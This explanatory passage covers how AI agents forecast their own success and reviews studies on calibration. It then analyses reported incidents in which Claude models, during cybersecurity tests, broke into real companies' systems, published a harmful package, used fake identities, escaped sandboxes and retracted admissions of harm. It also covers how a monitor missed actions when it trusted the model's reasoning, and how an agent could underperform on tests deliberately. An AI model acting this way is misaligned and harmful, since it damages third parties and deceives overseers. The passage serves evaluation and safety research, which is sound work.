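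The models may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that the trial could hardly have detected a modest benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that help from a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. We can conclude only that models from mid-2025 didn't turn many novices into competent laboratory workers during the trial, and later models may add more.

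## Asking an AI agent what it can achieve

Trials like these measure what an agent achieves, but its expectations of success also matter because they affect which tasks it takes on. If the agent is a language model, an assessor can ask it how likely it is to succeed and compare its answers with the results.

### The procedure

1. Choose the tasks and write down what counts as success on each.
2. Before the agent starts, ask for the probability that it will succeed.
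3. Ask again at set points during the attempt, and once more after the agent has finished.
4. Run every task, including those the agent expects to fail, and record the results.
5. Score calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Discrimination is how well they separate the tasks that succeed from the tasks that fail.

The first step, which is easy to neglect, is to define success precisely for each kind of task. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which describes a method for estimating whether agents will succeed, recommends this. For example, an assessor has to decide whether a program that works but is badly documented counts as a success. If the agent and the assessor use different definitions, their disagreement will look like miscalibration. If a faulty test rejects an agent's correct answers, the agent will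 also seem more overconfident than it is.

The second step is difficult with models that reason privately before they answer. Such a model may solve a short task while working out its forecast, so it then judges an answer it already has. Longer tasks mostly avoid this problem because the agent can't finish them without using its tools.

During the attempt, the assessor has to ask how confident the agent is about the whole task, because an agent can be right to feel confident about every step of a long task and still be likely to fail. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, instead asked them how confident they were that the current step would yield useful information. The study compares three ways to collect the answer: inside each tool call, in the text before the call, or through a separate request to the model. An assessor who compares two agents should use the same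 method for both.

### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose an agent predicts a 0.8 probability of solving each of ten tasks and solves five. Its overconfidence is its average forecast minus its success rate, or 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. This agent scores

(5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.34

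The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Here every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

If each task is a contract that pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, an agent that estimates its chance of success at 80% expects to earn 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60 per contract. It accepts all ten contracts but succeeds at only five, so it earns nothing overall.

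The next table compares it with two other agents that also solve five of the ten tasks.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every task | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the five it solves, 0.7 for the five it fails | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 for every task | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last two agents have the same Brier score, but one is overconfident and the other can't tell which tasks it can complete. An assessor can correct overconfidence without changing the agent. Subtracting 0.3 from the second agent's forecasts gives 0.6 and 0.4, so it accepts only the five contracts it can fulfil and earns $5. Subtracting 0.3 from the first agent's forecasts gives 0.5 for every contract, which doesn't help it choose between them.

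The Brier score is still useful because an agent can't expect to improve it by exaggerating. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, uses this property to train agents. If the true chance of success is p and the forecast is c, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first part doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when c equals p. For the agent that always answers 0.8, the two parts are 0.25 and 0.09.

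Ten tasks are enough to suggest overconfidence, since an agent with a true success rate of 0.8 would solve five or fewer only about 3% of the time. But the size of the overconfidence remains very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from 0 to 0.6. Estimating AUROC well usually takes hundreds of tasks.

### Coding tasks and costly contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* In the first, they showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each task without solving it, and warned that a later failure would have very serious consequences. They turned off private reasoning in the models that had it, then separately tested whether each model could do the tasks.

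Every model overestimated its success rate, though most discriminated better than chance. More capable models weren't generally better at judging themselves. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, although several discriminated better than most Claude models.

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received 512 sequences of nine contracts, and it gained $1 for each correct program and lost $1 for each incorrect one. With its earlier contracts still in view, the model estimated its probability of success on each new contract and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it wrote the program and received the result. The prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as evidence of overconfidence.

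The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. (Two models released later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had slightly different tasks.) Nine contracts, each either solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and each pattern appeared once, so half the contracts were within a model's ability. A model that accepted all of them or none would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract. Tasks that every model solves or every model fails are probably easier to tell apart than an ordinary mix, so the test may overstate how well models distinguish tasks they can solve from tasks they can't.

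The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most. By the fifth contract, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

None of the models fully corrected its overconfidence. By the ninth contract, all of them still put their chance of success above 0.5 on average. Most became only slightly better at telling the contracts they would succeed at from the ones they would fail, and several smaller models became worse. The successful learners earned more mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

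Because the models were risk-averse, a small drop in their forecasts of success could cause a large drop in acceptances. Barkan and colleagues measured this risk aversion from the probability of success at which each model switched from declining to accepting. Suppose a model that has earned nothing so far accepts only when its estimated probability of success is above 0.7. At 0.7 it is indifferent, so if gaining $1 has a value of 1, losing $1 must have a value v such that 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × v = 0. This gives v = −2.33, so a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. The models followed such thresholds fairly consistently, which is some evidence that their stated probabilities guided their choices.

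A cautious threshold can cancel out overconfident forecasts. A model whose forecasts are all 0.2 too high, and which accepts a contract only when its forecast is above 0.7, makes the same choices as a calibrated model with a threshold of 0.5. If a developer corrected the forecasts but left the threshold at 0.7, the model would start to decline profitable contracts.

Accurate self-knowledge can also make an agent more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues consider an agent that deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose it can solve 60% of the questions, thinks it can solve 80%, and wants to score 40%. It fails a random half of the questions it expects to get right, and scores only 30%. An assessor may notice such a low score, but a well-calibrated agent would score the 40% it wanted. Similarly, an agent helping with a cyberattack is less likely to be caught if it knows in advance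 which steps would fail.

### Forecasts during and after a task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one that had a technical fault. In each task, an agent has to fix a problem in an existing software project. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

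The researchers expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task, but most didn't. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Discrimination improved significantly between the first call and the end for four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off). Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, and some did worse.

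The Sonnet models' discrimination rose at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Suppose a model's confidence starts at 0.7 on both kinds of task. After ten calls it might be 0.9 on the tasks the model will solve and 0.75 on those it will fail, which separates them well. After forty calls it might be 0.9 on both, which no longer separates them.

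*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks require an average of 107 changed lines across about four files. The estimates came from a second agent built on the same model as the working agent. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the project but not run any code. Afterwards, it could also see the proposed solution. In one version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating whether the solution was correct.

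| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after it | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after it | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

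The overconfidence is large for every model and every kind of question. It doesn't seem to come from models favouring their own work. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's solutions higher than Gemini's.

The models' forecasts were less accurate than using each model's actual success rate as the forecast for every task. That constant forecast would give the three models Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, where lower is better. Their own best scores across the table's three conditions were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. An assessor who knows an agent's record on similar tasks would therefore do better to use its average success rate than to rely on these forecasts.

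All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after it, although they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from the task's difficulty. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because an agent might not find the name of a certain browser setting. After seeing a neat solution, it estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

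However, the differences in discrimination could easily be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All three models changed in the same direction, which is suggestive, but they worked on the same 100 tasks, so their results aren't independent.

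Asking a model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points compared with an ordinary review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered forecasts by about the same amount on correct and incorrect solutions, so the assessor could get the same benefit by subtracting a constant. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, it lowered forecasts more on incorrect solutions, which helps distinguish them from correct ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Searching for bugs also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

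Agreement among several models isn't a reliable guide either. Before the attempt, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts after 25%, 50% and 75% of each attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 87% to 67%. By contrast, Barkan's Sonnet models became more confident as they worked.

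The most likely reason is that Barkan's forecasts came from the agent doing the work, while Kaddour's came from a second agent that read an unfinished attempt. The working agent had been following its own plan and had often just completed a step of it. The second agent's prompt told it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, and at 75% of the way through, it may see a long series of attempted fixes and no solution. In this second role, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average forecast of 17% at that point and 61% when it saw a finished solution.

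The studies also used different models and tasks, so we can't be sure that the choice of judge explains the difference. To find out, someone would have to ask both the working agent and a second agent built on the same model, at the same points in the same attempts.

Falling confidence was no more informative than rising confidence. Successful and failed attempts had average forecasts within 0.05 of each other throughout, and Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successful ones. Its average forecast fell from 58% to 17%, passing the true success rate of 27%, so at some point it was not overconfident on average, even though it could barely tell success from failure. An assessor who stops a run whenever the forecast drops would stop good runs about as often as bad ones.

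Forecasts made during a task are also easy to score wrongly. Failed attempts often last longer than successful ones, so if an assessor pools the forecasts from every step, most of the late steps will come from failures. A forecast that simply falls with each step will then seem to predict failure. Hathidara found that the step number and the length of the agent's output alone gave AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86 in three simulated environments.

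The assessor can avoid this by comparing attempts only at the same step. Barkan and his co-authors did so, and carried each finished attempt's last forecast forward so that it still counted at later steps. A stricter method is to run each task several times and compare its successful attempts with its failed ones. This also removes differences in difficulty between tasks, which matters because an agent's forecasts may reflect how hard a task is but not how well the current attempt is going.

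### Newer models and trained forecasts

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, and two models small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks required typing commands to control a computer. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone. The researchers then ran each task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of a model's chance of success on that task than a single attempt.

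| Model | Success rate, easier set | Overconfidence, easier set | Success rate, harder set | Overconfidence, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 was the best calibrated, but much of its advantage comes from being better at the tasks. On the easier set, the models' average forecasts (about 86%, 77% and 80%) varied far less than their success rates. If models keep forecasting about 80% as their abilities improve, their overconfidence will shrink even if they get no better at predicting their own success, and it will return on harder tasks. All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

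An agent's forecast of its own success can be very misleading. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), while Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

GLM-5.2 is not the strongest model on the harder set, where Suvarna and colleagues report that the best systems solve 87% of tasks. We therefore can't infer from its results how well those systems judge themselves.

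Training can improve forecasts. Hathidara rewarded a small model from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B, for forecasts with good Brier scores. In a simulated household, this reduced its calibration error, the gap between forecast and success rate averaged over bands of similar forecasts, from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A developer could use such forecasts to decide which tasks to give the agent, but they would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt it.

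### From forecasting success to judging control

An agent's control over an outcome depends on how likely the outcome is both with and without the agent. A success forecast covers only the chance with the agent. For coding tasks, the chance without it usually matters little, because bugs rarely go away on their own. But if a colleague would fix 90% of the bugs by Friday anyway, the agent adds little to the chance that a bug is fixed by then.

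A caretaker agent could perfectly forecast the survival rate with the heater on and still be wrong about whether the heater makes a difference. To learn how much control the agent believes it has, the assessor has to ask for the probability of survival if the agent turns the heater on and the probability if it doesn't.

Barkan, Kaddour, Suvarna and their colleagues asked only for the first kind of probability. The closest research on the second kind comes from tests that psychologists designed for people.

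In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 lists of patients. Each list covered 20 to 100 patients and recorded whether each one had taken a treatment and whether they had recovered. Recovery was equally common with and without the treatment, so ΔP was zero. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, with 50 labelled "quite effective".

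| Model | Median rating | Share of ratings that were zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 20.5% |

Some ratings above zero are defensible because the treatments included established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever. One short list shouldn't outweigh a model's prior information that paracetamol works. But prior information can't explain the whole result, because the models gave ratings at least as high to invented treatments for invented diseases. A pull towards the middle of the scale, which we considered for people, can't explain GPT-4o mini's median of 75.7 either.

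The test has other limits. Carro and colleagues point out that they had no comparable human results, that models may avoid the ends of a scale, and that they didn't prompt the models to reason step by step. A model that counted the entries and calculated ΔP might do much better. The test also included only ineffective treatments, so it couldn't show whether the models would rate effective ones higher.

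The main limit for judging control is that the models read about other people's actions. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) note in an earlier version of the study that human participants sometimes decide for themselves whether to apply the treatment, while the models only observed. An agent that acts also chooses which evidence it sees, so it can make errors that an observer with a complete list would avoid.

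A newer study, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), compared models with human participants and found that the models inferred unsupported relationships more often in three tasks adapted from psychology. In two of them, most models preferred whichever option came with more positive statements. This resembles people's tendency to judge their control by how often they acted and got the result. But these tasks also didn't require the models to judge the effects of their own actions.

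*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that with a test modelled on Langer's illusion of control. The researchers told a model that an organisation had just hired it to supervise an activity that typically succeeds 50% of the time, and asked for its own chance of success. Most versions added a detail associated with skill: the model was competing against others, could run the activity as it liked, knew it well or would be deeply involved. The researchers counted any answer above 50% as an illusion of control. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias, GPT-4o scored 0.15.

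This is weak evidence of an illusion. Unlike someone choosing a lottery ticket, a supervisor who knows an activity well may succeed more often than a typical one, so an answer of 60% could be sensible given that detail. The test also involved no real activity, so the researchers couldn't compare the answers with results.

Another approach is to let models gamble and examine the reasons they give. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) used slot-machine and investment games and looked for phrases such as "my strategy" as signs of an illusion of control. Such phrases are clearer signs of error at a slot machine, where no strategy changes the odds, than in an investment game, where the player's choice can affect the result.

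The models in the tests by Carro and Malberg all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores may be a poor guide to current systems. For a more direct test, an assessor could give a current agent a simulated greenhouse and vary the heater's effect. The agent would run the greenhouse for a set number of nights, and on some of them a coin flip would determine whether the heater was on. Before and after the run, the agent would estimate the probability of survival with the heater on and with it off, and the assessor would compare the difference between the two estimates with the heater's true effect. Some of the heaters should work, so that the test can distinguish a realistic agent from a pessimistic one.

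## Checking the beliefs an agent acts on

An assessor can score an agent's forecast of success against the result. It is harder to check what the agent believes about its reach, the part of the world its actions affect. The agent's account of its reach may be false, and the agent may not act on it.

Suppose the owner tells the caretaker that the greenhouse next door is a mock-up full of plastic plants. The caretaker finds a switch that turns on the heating there, uses it freely and says that the plants are plastic. In fact they are alive, and the heat is killing them. The caretaker's stated belief is what it tells us about the plants, and its operative belief is the one its choices depend on. If the caretaker would stop on learning that the plants were alive, its belief that they were plastic was operative. If it would carry on anyway, that belief was not operative, and correcting it won't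 save the plants, even if the caretaker sincerely holds it.

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests, and Anthropic had to work out which beliefs had guided the models.

### The tests that reached the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) followed a review of 141,006 test runs. In each incident, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But a configuration mistake had left internet access open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests had noticed. The prompt set no limits on where the models could look.

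The three models met different signs that their surroundings were real:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and got into one company's database. Early on, it wrote that this would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it thought the date, 2026, must be staged. When real security scanners ran the package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.
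- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. It recognised that the website and its users were real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- **An internal research model** lost contact with its target when the test environment shut the target down. It tested whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

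In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models believing a prompt that was wrong. That made the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Anthropic also noted, cautiously, that the newest of the three models had behaved best.

By August 31, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also suspected motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In the full assessment of September 9, it concluded that the models had read the evidence with a bias toward continuing and had acted recklessly. It regretted having made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It reached the new conclusion by comparing the results of four kinds of check.

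### Reading the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so an assessor can compare that reasoning with the actions that follow. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was real, which alone rules out the simplest version of the July explanation.

For Mythos 5, the record seems to support that explanation. In its reasoning, the model treated 72% of the outputs it received as part of a simulation, took no position on 27%, and clearly identified only 1% as signs of the real internet. When Anthropic showed each output to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript, the copies attributed 79% to real systems. The internal model identified 31% of the evidence as real while deliberating, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

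Some of this difference is reasonable, because the copies hadn't read the prompt. Suppose an agent trusts its prompt enough to start with a 5% probability that the internet is real, and that each output it sees is four times as likely if the internet is real as if it is simulated. One output raises the probability to 17%, so the agent can reasonably still think it is in a simulation. But three independent outputs raise it to 77%, and five to 98%. The outputs Mythos 5 saw weren't independent, since a good replica would imitate many features of the internet at once. Even so, Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions without systematically testing which explanation was right.

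This check can fail because models don't always write down what influences them, and because the reasoning they do write can mislead whoever reads it. When Anthropic ran an automated monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50%. An assessor should therefore judge the actions before reading the agent's explanation.

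### Asking follow-up questions

An assessor can also cut off a transcript, insert a question and see how the model answers. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

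The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when told its reply would be a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

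Asking an agent about a belief can also create that belief. When asked whether it had authorisation to access the company's system, Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always acknowledged that it had no permission. The model may not have considered the matter until it was asked, because when Anthropic replayed key moments of the attack without asking anything, it questioned its authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

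Answers to leading questions are especially hard to interpret. The internal model at least partly admitted bias every time Anthropic asked, but in the exchange Anthropic published, the question had already described the bias in detail. An assessor should ask open questions before pointed ones, vary the wording, and put each question to a separate copy of the transcript so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.

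### Changing the evidence and rerunning

To find out which belief is operative, an assessor can change the evidence for it and see whether the agent acts differently:

1. Choose a point in the transcript shortly before an important decision.
2. Change one piece of evidence and leave everything else alone.
3. Let the agent continue many times from the original version and many times from the changed one.
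4. Compare what the agent says in the two sets of runs, and separately compare what it does.

Anthropic did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. Adding signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, with or without those signs. Its belief did affect its actions, but only an outright statement that the system was live on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time. Even then, it searched for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

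Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it believed it had permission. With the unmodified transcript, it acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record that showed an established business barely changed the rate, to 67%. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading information. An explicit prohibition in the user's message reduced it to zero.

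Reruns of the internal model undermined the most reassuring part of the July account. Restarted from the point where it had originally recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It always backed off when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the setting was real, never when the statement called the setting simulated, and 14% of the time when the opening was neutral. An assessor needs a neutral version like this for comparison, because inserting any text may change what an agent does.

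A low rate of stopping over ten actions doesn't show whether the model would have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Reruns also have weaknesses. An edited transcript may contain inconsistencies that the agent notices, and in the longer reruns another Claude model had to make up the outside systems' responses. The agent also picks up after its own earlier misconduct, which may make it more likely to continue. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the task's scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. A rerun from the middle of an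 attack therefore can't show how often the agent would start one.

### Examining internal activations

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic examined them with two tools. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. The other measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

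When Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) at which the model explicitly called it simulated. This might mean that the model had doubts it didn't express. But to interpret the 19%, an assessor would need to know how often the autoencoder gives the same result when the environment really is simulated.

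The autoencoder can also produce false descriptions, and even an accurate one may have an innocent explanation. In 4% of the follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 denied doing harm, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, such as building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions may only have summarised the text. Anthropic treats these results as weak support for its other findings.

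### Which checks changed the conclusion

| Model | What it said about its target | What stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | An outright statement that the system was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Signs that it had no permission |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Reasoning that began by calling the setting real |

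The comparison with fresh copies is the main evidence of biased reading, and the reruns are the main evidence of recklessness. Anthropic says it generally trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the reruns seem more informative for this question, because they measure what the models did when the evidence changed. Anthropic is also most confident in results that compare conditions, because a language model graded most of the outputs and its errors are likely to affect both conditions alike.

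Bias affects the probability an agent gives to doing real harm, while recklessness affects how high that probability can be before the agent stops. In one follow-up, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Suppose continuing gains 1 if the target is simulated and does harm h if it is real. At 5%, the expected gain and harm are equal when 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × h, so the agent should continue only if the harm is less than 19 times the gain. Attacking a real company to win an exercise surely fails that test. When asked why it was going ahead, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% without any new evidence, which made continuing easier to justify.

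Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that built the models. Anthropic hired METR to investigate independently. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and gave METR broad access to transcripts and employees, according to *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* in The Straits Times. METR does not appear to have published its findings by late November 2026. The Indian Express notes that METR's November report on Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report Anthropic had written in August.

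The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then repeat Anthropic's reruns with their own edits.

### How newer models behaved

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran models through them from the start. In a capture-the-flag task that a model could solve only by leaving the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

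Anthropic warns against treating these as rates for ordinary use. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work presents an impossible task with unclear limits. The newer models also did serious harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. If a model noticed that another language model had written the supposedly human messages, its conclusion was justified. Acting on that conclusion is still worrying, because the same reasoning led to real harm in the original incidents.

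The ranking of models also depends on the scenario. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all the replications. But its chart for a test of attempts to leave a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) shows 59% for Mythos 5, 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic instead had newer models continue the original transcripts for one turn, Opus 5 always declined to follow Mythos 5's plan but almost never declined to follow the internal model's.

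### Setting up the test

The assessor should inspect the infrastructure to find out what an agent can reach, because the agent may know only what the prompt told it. The inspection has to cover the machine the agent starts on and every other machine it can get to. In the internal model's test, the agent reached the internet through its targets. Anthropic now recommends blocking internet access by default, verifying the block before every evaluation, and having the model look for ways out under close supervision.

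Reviewing logs afterwards is useful but less reliable. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

The prompt should state the scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", not as a claim, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, an agent that finds a working connection has reason to think it is simulated. The instruction applies whether the connection is real or not. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that stating the environment's rules explicitly reduced attempts to go beyond them in Siren, a later Anthropic test. But an instruction can lose its effect within a few turns, as the reminders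 to Mythos 5 did, so it can't replace a technical barrier.

The assessor should also confirm that the task is solvable and give the agent a way to stop. When Anthropic added a penalty-free command for ending an impossible task, the internal model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In the January incident, the early Opus 4.6 tried to abort after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times and eventually broke into a third party's system.

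### Mistaking a test for reality, and reality for a test

An agent that mistakes a test for the real world may hold back, so the assessor underestimates what it can do. The opposite mistake may lead it to do irreversible harm. Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards this second mistake because so much of their training takes place in simulations. Acting as if nothing were real is unsafe, even if it may be reasonable for a model to start by assuming that it is in a simulation. If the possible harm is 1,000 times as large as the gain, even a 1% chance that the setting is real is enough reason to stop.

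A correct claim about internet access doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that this behaviour included using fake identities and that Anthropic considered it severe.

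Newer models do better in such tests, but they also seem to recognise tests more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the improvement in newer models.

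An agent's test scores could improve greatly just because it suspects more often that it is being tested. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 30% of runs, the measured rate of misbehavior is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%. If a later version suspects a test in 90% of runs, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, even though the agent still misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test.

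An agent that thinks "someone is judging my conduct" may behave better than usual, while one that thinks "none of this is real" may behave worse, as Mythos 5 did. Both beliefs count as evaluation awareness, so an assessor can't tell from how common it is whether test results are too good or too bad.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how a model's awareness of a test changed its behaviour. Anthropic had reported that internal readings linked this awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An assessor could estimate the effect by running the same task with stronger and weaker signs of a test, checking that the signs change what the agent believes, and comparing how often it misbehaves.

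## Revising the assessment after a change

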